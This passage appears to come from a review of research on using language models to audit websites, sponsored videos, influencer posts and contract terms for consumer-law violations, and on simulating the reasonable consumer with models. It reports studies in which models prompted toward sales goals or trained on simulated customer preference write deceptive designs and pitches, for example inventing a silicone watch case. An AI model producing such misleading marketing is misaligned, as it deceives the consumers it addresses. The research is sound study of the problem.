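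Detectors may also have to deal with dark patterns that language models wrote. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) had four models write 1,080 parts of online shops, such as carts and cancellation pages. Designers found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of them. Compared with neutral instructions, instructions that stressed business goals, such as maximizing sales, raised this share by 15.8 percentage points, while instructions that stressed users' interests lowered it by 5.8 points.

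### An agent that audits data brokers

Sun and colleagues tested in detail an agent that both explores and judges data brokers' websites. A broker can discourage requests for personal data by making the process confusing or tedious. The researchers took 475 websites from California's official register of data brokers, of which 456 were reachable, and drew 100 sites at random for people to label.

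An annotator in California went through the request process on each of the 100 sites, entering real personal details but never submitting the request. The annotator recorded the screen and described the experience aloud. Two annotators then used the recordings to decide which patterns from Gray and colleagues' ontology were present.

In one example, a privacy policy invites requests "via email or webform" but gives no email address there. The only form is behind a link labeled "Do Not Sell My Personal Information", which sounds like a different request. The annotators could mark the missing address as hidden information if it appeared elsewhere in the document, or as conflicting information if it did not appear at all. They could also mark the label as ambiguous, so a single process can contain several patterns.

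The annotators found 14 patterns, and their agreement (kappa) rose from 0.52 to 0.74 after they discussed their disagreements. The researchers kept only the eight patterns that occurred at least 20 times, so the study provides no evidence on rarer ones.

The agent used GPT-5 to interpret each page's code and screenshots. It followed the same procedure as the annotators and reported, for each of the eight patterns, whether it was present and what evidence supported the answer. The researchers tried four sets of instructions, each adding something to the previous one:

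| Instructions | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and definitions only | 70.8% | 61.0% | 60.1% | 60.5% | 78.1% |
| With an auditor's role | 63.6% | 49.9% | 73.3% | 59.4% | 71.1% |
| With worked examples | 83.5% | 79.9% | 74.0% | 76.9% | 95.8% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 86.7% | 88.0% | 74.4% | 80.7% | 98.5% |

The last column gives the share of correctly identified patterns for which the agent also cited the right evidence and explained the harm correctly.

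Telling the agent to act as an auditor made it flag more practices, but it got no better at telling deceptive ones from legitimate ones. Worked examples helped most because they taught the agent what not to flag, raising precision by 30 points while recall barely changed. Step-by-step reasoning appeared to help a little more, but that gain could be due to chance.

The researchers wrote the worked examples from the labeled cases on the same 100 sites they used for scoring. They removed details that would identify particular companies and added some examples from the literature. The agent still received a summary of how the annotators had resolved these cases, so it would probably do somewhat worse on unfamiliar sites. The researchers later ran the agent on the other 356 sites, but nobody labeled those.

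Performance with the best instructions varied widely by pattern:

| Pattern | Example | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding steps | A separate request for each email address | 95.2% | 90.9% | 93.0% |
| Visual prominence | Other elements draw attention away from the request | 84.0% | 100.0% | 91.3% |
| Creating barriers | An excessive demand for identification | 91.3% | 85.7% | 88.4% |
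| Feedforward ambiguity | A link leads somewhere unexpected | 94.1% | 76.2% | 84.2% |
| Information without context | Instructions appear only under "Contact Us" | 93.3% | 75.7% | 83.6% |
| Conflicting information | Two pages give incompatible instructions | 95.7% | 71.0% | 81.5% |
| Privacy mazes | Instructions are scattered over several pages | 61.5% | 72.7% | 66.7% |
| Hidden information | A page on privacy rights omits a way to apply | 85.0% | 40.5% | 54.8% |

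The agent did best on patterns it could find in one place, such as an extra form field. It was less reliable when it had to compare pages or notice that something was missing. It found every case in which a prominent element distracted from the request, but fewer than half of the cases of hidden information. This suggests that on the supplement page it could miss the grey line, which matters more than the large headline.

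### An error in the prevalence figures

The underlying counts can be worked out from the published percentages. For hidden information, the 69.9% accuracy and the precision and recall in the table fit 93 completed sites, where the annotators marked 42, the agent flagged 20, and 17 were in both groups. The same calculation for all eight patterns gives 225 flags, 198 of them correct, and 266 human labels. These totals reproduce the published overall precision of 88.0% and recall of 74.4%, so the counts are very likely correct.

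The annotators' counts conflict with another of the paper's tables, which estimates how common each pattern is. That table gives the "ground truth" prevalence of hidden information on the labeled sites as 21.1%, but the annotators marked 42 of 93 sites, or about 45%. The published figure is close to the share that the agent flagged, 20 of 93, or about 22%. Similarly, the table gives 26.1% for conflicting information, which the agent flagged on about 26% of sites and the annotators marked on about 35%. For seven of the eight patterns, the published figure is closer to the agent's flags than to the human labels, so the researchers seem to have reported the agent's output under the wrong heading.

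The mistake makes the agent's estimates for the other sites look more accurate than they are. The agent flagged hidden information on 21.1% of the sites it completed in the wider deployment, the same as the "ground truth" figure for the labeled sites. Because of the mistake, this match shows only that the agent flagged the pattern equally often in both groups. If its precision and recall were the same in both groups, about 44% of the sites in the wider deployment had hidden information.

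The annotators marked a pattern as present in about 37% of the combinations of site and pattern, so an agent that never flagged anything would have been right about 63% of the time. The agent given only the auditor's role was right 63.6% of the time, although it did find most of the patterns. With the best instructions, the agent missed 68 patterns, 25 of them cases of hidden information.

### Why the agent fell short

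The agent could not audit a site without finishing its visit. In the wider deployment, the agent's software reported success on 89% of sites, but this fell to 79% after the researchers added checks for problems such as partly explored forms. On the labeled sites, the rate fell from 95% to 87%. Anyone who uses such an agent for monitoring therefore needs an independent check that it has finished, because an incomplete visit can look like a site with no dark patterns.

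Slightly more than half of the failures came from crashes and other technical faults or from security measures, such as the puzzles websites use to block automated visitors. The researchers did not try to get around these measures, partly for ethical reasons. In another 24% of failures, the agent found the request form but did not uncover all its fields. In 10%, it never found a way to make a request.

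If an agent cannot find the form, consumers may have trouble too, and the cause could be a dark pattern. The researchers could not tell whether the site or the agent was at fault, so they counted these visits as failures and left them out of the prevalence estimates. This is cautious, but it may exclude some of the most obstructive companies from the results.

On sites where the agent finished, it sometimes missed relevant links that looked like ordinary text and relevant information inside sections that open only when clicked. The researchers suggest making the agent open every such section before it reaches a conclusion. They also suspect that the model loses details from earlier pages as a visit gets longer, which would explain why it had trouble with instructions that contradicted each other. They propose that the agent keep a structured record of important facts, such as each way of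 submitting a request, and compare the entries at the end.

Even with all the facts, the agent had to judge what was reasonable. A data broker should check a person's identity before it hands over personal data, so that a stranger can't get it. But a demand for a passport or a face scan may be excessive and discourage people from requesting their data. Whether a check is reasonable depends on how sensitive the data is and whether a simpler check would do. The researchers recommend that the agent record the facts separately from its judgment and mark borderline cases as uncertain, instead of always answering yes or no.

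The scores suggest that this problem was smaller in the experiment than the researchers' discussion implies. "Creating barriers", the category that includes excessive identity checks, had a precision of 91.3% and a recall of 85.7%, among the best results. The agent may already have had a similar standard to the annotators' for what is excessive. It may also have learned from the worked examples where they drew the line, and a regulator or court might draw it elsewhere.

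The agent cost about $0.52 a site on average, or less than $250 for all 456 sites. The researchers recommend using it for triage, with people deciding the borderline cases. At that price an agency could check the whole register regularly, and most of the expense would be staff time spent reviewing the flags. Finding the agent's misses would cost more, because the agency would also have to examine a random sample of the sites that the agent passed.

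## Sorting practices into legal categories

The detectors described so far check for features described in design catalogs, such as one button being more prominent than another, but an enforcement official needs to know which legal provision a practice might break. Several research teams have tested how well models assign legal categories. No court or authority decided the correct answers in these tests, so what a score means depends on who assigned the labels and how they defined them.

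### Sponsored segments in videos for children

ChildSafeAds is a shared task, a competition in which teams run their own systems on the same data. Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues built it from YouTube videos on channels likely to reach children and teenagers (*ChildSafeAds Shared Task 2026*, 2026). It received 21 entries in August 2026.

The organizers wanted to find advertising without relying on creators to disclose it, so they started from SponsorBlock, a browser extension that skips sponsored parts of videos. Its users mark where each sponsored segment starts and ends, and vote on each other's marks. The organizers selected well-rated segments, screened the channels with keywords and a language model, and followed a link in each video's description to a sales page, which left 3,360 segments from 939 channels. YouTube's "Includes paid promotion" label was missing from 45.5% of the videos,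 so an authority that searched only for labeled videos would miss those.

For each segment, a system had to identify the type of offer, such as physical goods or digital content, and assign the product to one or more of twelve categories. It also had to raise any of six legal risk flags that applied. The flags draw on the UCPD, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Audiovisual Media Services Directive (AVMSD), an EU law on television and online video.

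| Flag | When it applies | Main legal basis | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claim | The promotion may mislead through what it says or omits | UCPD Articles 6 and 7 | 1,796 |
| Inadequate disclosure | A disclosure exists but may not be clear enough for the audience | UCPD Articles 6 and 7, blacklist entry 11; AVMSD; DSA | 868 |
| Undisclosed advertising | The transcript, description and YouTube label contain no disclosure | Same as above | 515 |
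| Direct exhortation | The speaker presses children to buy, or to get an adult to buy | Blacklist entry 28 | 452 |
| Age-restricted or prohibited product | The product is, for example, a betting service | AVMSD; DSA | 92 |
| Unhealthy food | The food is high in fat, salt or sugar | AVMSD; DSA | 50 |

A segment can have several flags, and 768 segments had none. In one example, the speaker names a betting company as the sponsor and says that a bet cannot lose. The segment is flagged for an age-restricted product and a misleading claim. It has no disclosure flag because the speaker named the sponsor, even though YouTube's label was missing. An official applying the UCPD's rule on vulnerable groups would also have to ask whether a child understands what a sponsor is.

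The organizers scored each task by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for all labels with equal weight. The best mean score across the three tasks was 0.735. The highest score on the legal flags was 0.653, lower than the highest scores on the type of offer (0.850) and the product category (0.824). The team with the highest score on the flags describes its system in *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026). The overall winner scored 0.600 on the flags.

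Small differences in score between entries mean little, because rare labels count as much as common ones in the mean score. The test set of 503 segments had 259 misleading claims and only five cases of unhealthy food. The second-placed team set three labels by hand, and without them its mean score would have been 0.654 instead of 0.726.

### Labels made by a model

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, produced the labels. The organizers, who included a legal expert, reviewed samples and revised the definitions. They measured how stable the labels were by having another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna, relabel 504 segments, rather than by having two people label the same segments independently. The two models chose the same type of offer for 94.4% of segments, the same product categories for 66.3%, and the same full set of risk flags for 44.4%.

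Some of this decline is expected, since each segment has one type of offer but can have several flags, and every flag had to match. The counts for individual flags are more worrying. GPT-5.4 flagged 118 of the 504 segments as inadequately disclosed, and GPT-5.6-luna flagged only 20 of those. GPT-5.6-luna also flagged a misleading claim in 128 of the 244 segments where GPT-5.4 had flagged none. Both flags require a judgment about how an audience would understand the promotion.

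GPT-5.4 was also inconsistent with itself. One team found that it gave nearly identical segments in the training data the same full set of flags only 43% to 63% of the time.

A system trained on these labels learns to reproduce GPT-5.4's judgments, including its mistakes, and a system that applied the law better than GPT-5.4 would lose points where the two disagreed. The 0.653 therefore measures agreement with GPT-5.4. Steigerwald and colleagues say their scores reflect "one operationalisation of the law, not compliance", and Bertaglia and colleagues give a similar warning. Systems could also get some answers right by recognizing the advertiser, since 70.4% of the test segments promoted one that also appeared in the labeled data.

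### What the sales page and the legal text added

The organizers recorded how much evidence each system used, from the transcript alone to the text of the linked sales page, because collecting more evidence takes more resources. Four teams reported in detail what each source contributed. The sales page helped their systems identify the product, raising the product-category score by 0.116 for Steigerwald and colleagues and by 0.128 for another team. On the legal flags, the page raised the first team's score by 0.013 and lowered the other's by 0.031, while a third team found no measurable change.

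One likely reason is that the seller writes the sales page. If a YouTuber repeated the claim that the sleep supplement is "clinically shown to improve sleep", the sales page would probably make the same claim, and neither would show whether the studies exist. The page also doesn't show how clearly the video disclosed the sponsorship. Some of the pages may also have been the wrong ones, because the organizers could not confidently match a link to the promotion for 1,208 segments and used the first working page in the description instead.

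Two teams also gave a model the relevant legal provisions, but it did no better than with the definitions of the flags alone. This makes sense, because the definitions settle questions that the law leaves open. For example, entry 28 of the EU blacklist bans directly urging children to buy. The organizers decided that a general instruction to click a link, download an app or use a discount code does not count. A model can't learn that from entry 28, and an official might disagree with the organizers.

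Training on labeled examples helped much more than written instructions. In internal tests by Steigerwald and colleagues, small models given only an optimized prompt scored at most 0.37 on the flags, while the best trained model scored 0.69. Larger models might need less training, but the gap suggests that the definitions alone were not enough for small models to apply them as GPT-5.4 did.

### Hidden advertising on Instagram

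Every segment in ChildSafeAds was already marked as advertising, so the competition did not test whether a system could find advertising. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, did test this. The researchers collected 1,143 English-language Instagram posts by influencers on an official Dutch register: 592 properly disclosed advertisements, 127 hidden advertisements and 424 ordinary posts. Experts in the field separated the hidden advertisements from the ordinary posts. The researchers removed cues such as "#ad" from the disclosed posts, so that the models had to recognize the advertising from the rest of the text.

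The study tested three small, inexpensive models on three versions of the task. The first prompt only named the two relevant Dutch advertising codes, which are industry self-regulation, not legislation. The second included the full text of the codes, and the third added the official explanatory notes.

The best F1 was 0.93, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the text of the codes. This is a good score, but a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.88, and labeling every post an advertisement would score 0.77. On 95 posts where the first two experts disagreed or were unsure, the best F1 was 0.80, and the simple classifier fell to 0.57. The models' advantage over the simple classifier was therefore larger on these harder posts, though they were also less reliable there.

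Adding the text of the codes to the prompt made almost no difference to Gemini's accuracy and made OpenAI's GPT-5 nano worse at finding hidden advertisements. GPT-5 nano recognized 87% of them when it had only the names of the codes, 79% with the full text and 76% with the explanatory notes. It became slightly better at recognizing ordinary posts, so the legal text seems to have made it less likely to call any post an advertisement. The researchers suspect that the models rely more on promotional language they learned during training than on the rules in the prompt.

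The legal text did improve the explanations. Two research assistants with legal training rated Gemini's and GPT-5 nano's explanations of 60 posts and marked seven kinds of error. The table gives the share of ratings with each error, averaged over the two models.

| Error | Names of codes only | Full text | Full text and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites no provision | 80% | 4% | 2% |
| Cites provisions unclearly | 31% | 14% | 18% |
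| Misinterprets a provision | 10% | 9% | 7% |
| Misreads a clue in the post | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Invents a provision | 6% | 1% | 1% |
| Invents something about the post | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Contradicts its own conclusion | 0% | 1% | 0% |

With the full text, the models almost always cited something and almost never invented provisions, but misinterpretations hardly declined. Average helpfulness rose from about 3.3 to between 4.1 and 4.4 on a five-point scale. These figures are rough because the two assistants' agreement, corrected for chance, was low (0.37).

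Gui and colleagues also report that models misread clues most often in hidden advertisements, in 28.57% of cases. That figure is six of 21 ratings from one model with one prompt. Across both models and all three prompts, the rate was about 10% for hidden advertisements and 12% for ordinary posts.

One of the researchers, a senior legal scholar, examined four explanations closely and compared them to the work of "a rather poorly performing first-year law student". All four mentioned the article that defines advertising, but none applied its conditions, such as whether the promotion was direct or indirect. Some discussed irrelevant articles. An advertising regulator could use such a model to find posts worth checking, but its staff would have to write the legal reasoning themselves. Current models may well write better explanations.

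### Unfair contract terms

Research on contract terms gives a clearer example of what helps a model apply a legal standard. The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive covers the content of contracts rather than deceptive selling, but it poses a similar problem. Under the directive, as quoted in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), a term that the parties did not negotiate individually is unfair if, "contrary to the requirement of good faith", it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment.

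In 2019 Marco Lippi and colleagues presented CLAUDETTE, a program that finds potentially unfair clauses in online terms of service, and a set of clauses that experts had labeled. *Efficient Prompt Optimisation for Legal Text Classification with Proxy Prompt Evaluator* (2025) reports that later researchers improved the methods, but that a 2022 study found such classifiers very sensitive to changes in wording. A company could therefore avoid detection by rephrasing a clause without changing its legal effect.

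Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite a written policy based on the directive and on the eight types of clause in the CLAUDETTE data, such as limits on the company's liability, the right to change the contract unilaterally, and compulsory arbitration. The model found 94.7% of the unfair clauses, but only 68.6% of the clauses it flagged were unfair. It flagged as unfair 51.1% of the lawful clauses about liability or the scope of the service, often because it mistook a lawful description of what the service covers for an unlawful limit on liability.

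The researchers then had a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, study the smaller model's mistakes on 480 labeled clauses and write short rules to correct them. The smaller model had to state which rule it used for each decision, so the researchers' program could track which rules corrected mistakes and which caused new ones, and keep, rewrite or delete them accordingly. Within each section of the policy, the rules for lawful exceptions came before those for violations. On 350 new clauses, the final list of 11 rules corrected 46 mistakes and caused nine, and macro-F1 rose from 74.9% to 86.0%.

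About half of the 350 test clauses were unfair, compared with 10.7% in the full test collection. The researchers kept nearly all the unfair clauses but only 179 of about 1,400 lawful ones, chosen because their wording resembled that of unfair clauses. On whole contracts, any false alarms among the lawful clauses left out of the test would lower precision further.

The learned rules describe where CLAUDETTE's annotators drew the line between fair and unfair terms, which the directive's text does not specify. Like the worked examples in the data-broker audit, the rules mostly taught the model what not to flag.

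Even a careful translation of the directive into logic can go wrong. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* compares how two models, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.5, formalized the phrase "not individually negotiated". One provision treats terms as not negotiated when the seller drafted them in advance and the consumer could not influence them. Another requires a seller who claims that a standard term was negotiated to prove it. GLM-5.1 treated either provision as sufficient, while Kimi-K2.5 required both. The directive says that terms meeting the first provision are "always" to be regarded as not negotiated, which favors GLM-5.1's reading. A program using Kimi-K2.5's version could miss a standard term that the directive covers.

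### Customers' reports of lawbreaking

Customers' reviews and posts can also reveal violations. *LegalLens Shared Task 2024* (Hagag, Harpaz and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition on such texts, with data from Darrow.ai, a legal technology company. In the first task, systems had to mark the words that name the law, the violation, the violator and the victim. The best F1 was 0.416. The winning system did fairly well on laws (0.73) and violations (0.63), but very badly on violators (0.04). Systems got credit only for marking exactly the right words.

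In the second task, systems had to decide whether a summary of a legal complaint supported a text such as a customer's post, contradicted it or did neither. One pair of texts concerned unsolicited automated phone calls about a car. The best F1 score was 0.853, modestly above the organizers' baseline of 0.807.

Language models, not customers, wrote most of these texts from real complaints and news articles, and experts checked them. Only 107 of the 473 labeled pairs in the second task concerned consumer protection. A high score shows that a system can match a post to an existing complaint, which would help a law firm find people a company may have harmed. It does not show that the system could recognize a violation nobody had complained about.

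### A sales pitch and the facts about the product

A model can produce deceptive advertisements. For *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write electronics sales pitches that simulated customers would prefer. They then used GPT-4o to check the pitches for misrepresentation, citing Section 5 of the FTC Act as the legal basis.

El and Zou give the example of a model writing a sales pitch for a Garmin watch case. Before training, the model didn't mention the material. After one kind of training it mentioned "high-quality materials", and after another it described the case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone. They treat the silicone claim as clear misrepresentation and "high-quality materials" as a gray area.

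Checking a pitch against a description is much easier than applying the FTC's test, because it requires no judgment about how buyers would understand the pitch. The check still covers part of the law, since a seller needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim and a model that invents a material has none. But it would flag a true statement if the case really were silicone, and it would pass a pitch that repeated a false description.

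The question given to GPT-4o does not fit this comparison well. GPT-4o had to judge whether the pitch recommends, justifies or minimizes conduct that would be an "unfair or deceptive act or practice in or affecting commerce". Read literally, that question fits a guide to cheating customers better than a false claim about a watch case. The researchers checked 20 pitches by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 18, but that sample is too small to show much about how many misleading pitches GPT-4o missed.

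The researchers' best-known sales result is a 14% rise in deceptive marketing after training, from 2.28% to 2.60% of Llama's pitches, or about three more pitches in a thousand. They ran the check three times. In the second and third runs, the share was 2.54% both before and after training, so the whole rise comes from the first run. With a different set of simulated customers, the share rose more, from 2.44% to 3.58%.

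### What the tests measured in place of the law

Each test replaced a legal question with one that a model or an annotator could answer from the available text.

| Test | Legal question | What the test checked instead |
|---|---|---|
| ChildSafeAds, misleading claims | Would the claim mislead the average consumer, or the average child if aimed at children, and affect a decision? | Whether GPT-5.4 considered the claim misleading |
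| ChildSafeAds, inadequate disclosure | Would the audience recognize the segment as advertising? | Whether GPT-5.4 found the words of the disclosure clear enough |
| Gui and colleagues | Does the post meet the codes' definition of advertising, including any link between influencer and advertiser? | Whether experts thought so from the post |
| CLAUDETTE data | Does the term cause a significant imbalance, contrary to good faith? | Whether it belongs to one of eight types, as experts labeled them |
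| LegalLens, second task | Did the company break the law? | Whether a complaint supports the customer's account |
| *Moloch's Bargain* | Would the pitch mislead reasonable consumers about something material? | Whether GPT-4o objected to the pitch, in practice mostly over facts missing from the product description |

The direct exhortation flag is probably the closest to the law, because entry 28 bans the practice whatever its effect. A speaker's words are usually enough to apply the flag, though the organizers chose a narrow reading. The inadequate disclosure flag is much further from the law, because whether a child notices a disclosure depends on its timing and on what is visible on the screen, and the ChildSafeAds data contain no images.

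None of the tests has a separate label for whether a practice would change a consumer's decision. Article 6 of the UCPD requires that finding, so a system that scored perfectly on the misleading-claim flag could still be wrong about whether a practice is unlawful.

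## Can a model stand in for the reasonable consumer?

Most of the systems described so far judged a practice. American and EU law judge most practices by how a hypothetical buyer would respond, so a model could also take the role of that buyer. Social scientists already use language models in place of survey participants, a method called silicon sampling. In consumer law, this would mean showing a sales page to a model many times, asking each time what the page offers, and treating the answers as poll responses.

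### A prediction, a norm or a mixture

Such a poll could settle a case only if the reasonable consumer standard is a prediction about real people. On that view, an advertisement is deceptive when enough actual buyers would misunderstand it, which a good survey can measure. But if the standard is a norm about how carefully people ought to read, a court might refuse to protect even a large number of buyers because they should have known better.

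The law considers both how consumers actually respond and how a reasonable consumer would respond. The FTC's "significant minority" must be made up of reasonable people, and the EU's typical consumer is not a statistical average.

Legal scholars have argued longest over the reasonable person of negligence law (the law of carelessly caused harm), a standard closely related to the reasonable consumer. In *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, Jaeger (2021) sorts their theories. Some compare the defendant with the average person, and others with unusually careful people. Under the economic theory, a defendant is negligent if they skipped a precaution that cost less than the expected harm. Hybrid theories combine what people do with what they should do. Kevin Tobia found support for a hybrid theory in 2018. Participants' estimates of a "reasonable" amount, such as an interest rate, fell between other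 participants' estimates of the average and the ideal.

Jaeger tested which theory lay people apply. Ninety-nine Americans acted as jurors in four invented lawsuits against companies that had skipped a safety measure. Jaeger varied whether 10% or 90% of others in the company's position would have taken the measure, and whether it cost 0.5 or 1.5 times the expected harm. Participants found the company negligent 77% of the time when 90% would have taken the measure, and 49% of the time when 10% would have. Cost made no reliable difference, even in a second experiment with 111 people and a much larger gap between cheap and expensive measures.

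In two more experiments, Jaeger varied the share of careful companies or people from 0% to 90%. Negligence verdicts generally became more common as the share rose, with no clear threshold at one half. Something other than custom and cost also influenced participants, since 42% in the first experiment found the company negligent even when the measure was both rare and not worth its price.

These were negligence cases, but if people judge advertising the same way, they will go by what most buyers would have understood. That would protect consumers less than the FTC's significant-minority test.

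Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg, in *How to make a reasonable person*, studied whom people picture when they apply a reasonable-person standard. They wrote 11 cases, including one about a woman who shot her violent husband, and listed 15 features of each defendant, from age and hobbies to the actions that led to the harm. Participants chose 59% of the features when asked which ones a reasonable person in the same situation would share, but only 6%, nearly all of them actions, when asked which would differ. People seem to start from the defendant and change the unusual behavior that the defendant could control.

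Participants disagreed more about whether the standard itself should include personal traits. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated a generic reasonable person 68 on average. Versions with one of the defendant's demographic traits averaged 55, but many individual ratings were close to 0 or 100. Consumer law partly settles this question by requiring officials to consider the age or illness of people the seller targeted. Choosing which traits to give a simulated consumer is therefore a legal decision.

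### How litigants measure deception now

When parties dispute what an advertisement means, the usual evidence is a consumer survey. Participants look at the advertisement and answer questions that run from broad to narrow, an order known as a funnel. For the invented sleep supplement, the first question might be "What does this page tell you about the offer?" and the next "What, if anything, does it say about payment?" Participants would then choose between "I will be charged if I do nothing", "I will not be charged" and "I don't know". This closed question comes last because its options can suggest ideas that participants didn't get from the advertisement.

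A control group answers the same questions about a version of the page without the suspect feature, in this case one that gives the $59.95 charge in large type. Suppose 45% of the main group and 20% of the control group expect no charge. Since 20% misunderstand even the clear page, the small type accounts for the other 25 percentage points.

American courts have no fixed percentage of consumers who must be misled for an advertisement to count as deceptive. In 1973 an appeals court upheld an FTC order against the tire maker Firestone and was reluctant to overturn a finding of deception if the advertisement had misled 15%, or even 10%, of buyers. In a 2019 dispute between the yogurt makers Danone and Chobani, the judge found Danone's survey persuasive evidence that an "overwhelming percentage" of consumers had misunderstood the phrase "33% less sugar". Courts also reject deception claims without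 any survey. In 2024 an appeals court held that the phrase "up to 50% longer lasting" on batteries would not deceive a reasonable consumer.

In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) criticizes judges for relying on intuition in such cases, since their education and working lives are far from typical. But surveys, the alternative, are slow and expensive. One survey cost the federal government $65,000, according to a 2004 FTC notice that Arbel cites. A federal agency must also hold a 60-day comment period and then get approval before it collects information from ten or more people. When the FTC reviewed its policy on "Made in USA" claims in 2020, it relied on a survey that was about 25 years old.

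Survey answers have become cheaper to collect. Patel and colleagues paid 500 people an average of $12.57 an hour for a questionnaire that took less than seven minutes, or about $700 before any platform fees. Much of the remaining cost of a litigation survey probably comes from designing it and defending it in court. A simulated survey would need the same work, so it would save less money than the difference in price per answer suggests.

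### Three experiments rerun with models

Arbel makes a detailed case for simulation by rerunning three published experiments on how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contract terms. Eight models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium, took the place of the participants and made nearly 10,000 decisions.

The models made each decision in a new session, with no memory of their earlier answers. In the first two experiments, Arbel randomly varied the story, much as researchers do with people, so a model could not adjust its answers to be consistent across versions. Arbel ran every experiment both with and without personas, which were short descriptions of invented Americans with details such as age, income, politics and temperament. The main question was whether changing the story moved the models' answers in the same direction as people's.

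The table shows the average change in the first two experiments. The models' figures come from the runs with personas.

| Change in the story | Scale | Change among people | Change among models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of others would take the precaution, not 10% | Negligence, 0 to 21 | +4.98 | +9.71 |
| The precaution is worth its cost | Negligence, 0 to 21 | +1.11 (could be chance) | +4.41 |
| The seller lies about reward points, not about the product | Consent, 1 to 7 | +1.04 | +0.35 |
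| The seller lies about reward points, not about the product | Importance of the lie, 1 to 7 | +0.85 | +1.40 |

Arbel ran Jaeger's negligence experiment on seven models. Like people, the models gave more weight to custom than to cost. But custom affected them about twice as much as it affected people, and cost affected them about four times as much. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro gave cost more weight than custom. Mistral Medium came closest to the human results.

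Arbel points out that legal textbooks emphasize cost, so a model that merely repeated them would have put cost first. That is a fair argument, but the models reacted strongly to cost, which suggests that they absorbed some of the textbook view. Without personas, cost moved their ratings by 6.75 points, nearly as much as the 8.50 points for custom. Personas made the models' response to cost more like the human response, but made their response to custom less like it.

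The consent experiment came from a 2020 article by Roseanna Sommers. A customer buys something mainly to earn reward points and plans to give the product away. In one version the clerk lies about what the product is, and in the other the clerk lies about whether the purchase earns points. People thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet they also thought the customer who heard it had consented more. Seven of the eight models showed the first pattern, and seven showed the second. With personas, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers showed no real difference in consent.

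The models' absolute ratings were much further off. People rated the customer's consent at 3.68 or 4.72 out of 7, depending on the lie, while the models averaged 2.08 and 2.42. Arbel suspects that the gap comes from training models to be cautious about consent. A model that rates consent much lower than people do would be a poor guide to whether ordinary customers think they agreed to a subscription.

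The third experiment, by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, had a single condition, in which a company promises no fees but its fine print allows a $2.99 charge for each payment it processes. Participants rated how far the customer had consented, how fair the fee was, and how likely a court was to enforce it. Like lay people, all eight models gave enforcement the highest rating and fairness the lowest.

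Lawyers in the original study ranked the three in the same order, so this result does not show that the models respond more like consumers than like lawyers. Arbel also measured the distance between the ratings themselves. The ratings of five models were closer to lay people's, and those of three (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium) were closer to the lawyers', a split that could easily be due to chance. Arbel describes the lawyers in one place as coming from Harvard and Yale and in another as clerks in California courts, so it is unclear who they were.

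The large number of decisions makes these results look more certain than they are. Running Gemini another thousand times gives a better estimate of what Gemini will answer, but it adds no evidence of what people think. As evidence about people, the sample is closer to eight models and three experiments.

None of the three experiments tested advertising. Two involved lying sellers, but the participants knew about the lie before they answered. In a deception survey, participants see only what a buyer would see, and the researcher checks whether they form a false belief. Someone who judges a known lie as the public does may still read a sales page far more carefully than most people would.

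Arbel nevertheless expects simulation to be most valuable in consumer protection, where, Arbel says, the legal question is itself empirical. Arbel proposes testing a juice label that says "made from natural fruit" by showing some simulated shoppers only the front and others the ingredients too. The test would resemble a proper survey with a control group, but Arbel did not run it. The only evidence about a sales claim is a single chat, in which GPT-4.5 called "made in the USA" misleading for a bicycle with a Chinese frame.

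### Where models and people gave different answers

None of Patel and colleagues' 25 questions about reasonable amounts concerned advertising either. The closest was how far a used car's true mileage could reasonably differ from the 150,000 miles on its odometer. A randomly chosen model answer allowed a larger discrepancy than a randomly chosen person's answer about 82% of the time. The models' answers were therefore more lenient than the public's about an inaccuracy that an FTC official would probably call a material misrepresentation.

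The models' answers also tended to favor companies and the government. The median person thought a car maker should spend 15% of its profits on extra safety features, while the median model answer was 5%. People would let an employer bar a former worker from joining competitors for six months, while the models' answer was twelve. People thought the government could reasonably detain an immigrant for 10 days before deportation, while the models' answer was 90. Patel and colleagues write that no average was wildly different, which is hard to reconcile with the ninefold gap on detention.

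If models have the same tendency when they read advertisements, simulated consumers will forgive sellers too easily. The study is weak evidence for this, since a person's view about immigration may have little to do with how they read a price.

### Prompts that change more than intended

Changing one detail of a prompt may unintentionally change others. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and about 1,000 Americans whether they would buy each of 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the normal price. As prices rose, fewer people said they would buy, but the model said yes more often at first and then less often, so it seemed to prefer a moderately expensive product to a cheap one.

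When Gui and Toubia prompted the model to fill in other details, it gave higher-priced products higher previous prices and more expensive competitors. This makes sense, because in ordinary data a high price often goes with an expensive shop, but in an experiment only the price should change. Human participants bring their own memories and circumstances, which stay the same whatever price they see, whereas the model simulates a customer to fit the prompt. Similarly, if a researcher enlarged the supplement page's grey line to make a control page, the model might simulate a more experienced shopper, and the comparison would not isolate the effect of the type size.

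As Gui and Toubia added more personal characteristics to the prompt, the model's errors first shrank and then grew. When they specified the price of a competing drink, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never otherwise. Real shoppers are less attentive. Mentioning a disclosure in the prompt could similarly make a simulated shopper notice something a real shopper might miss.

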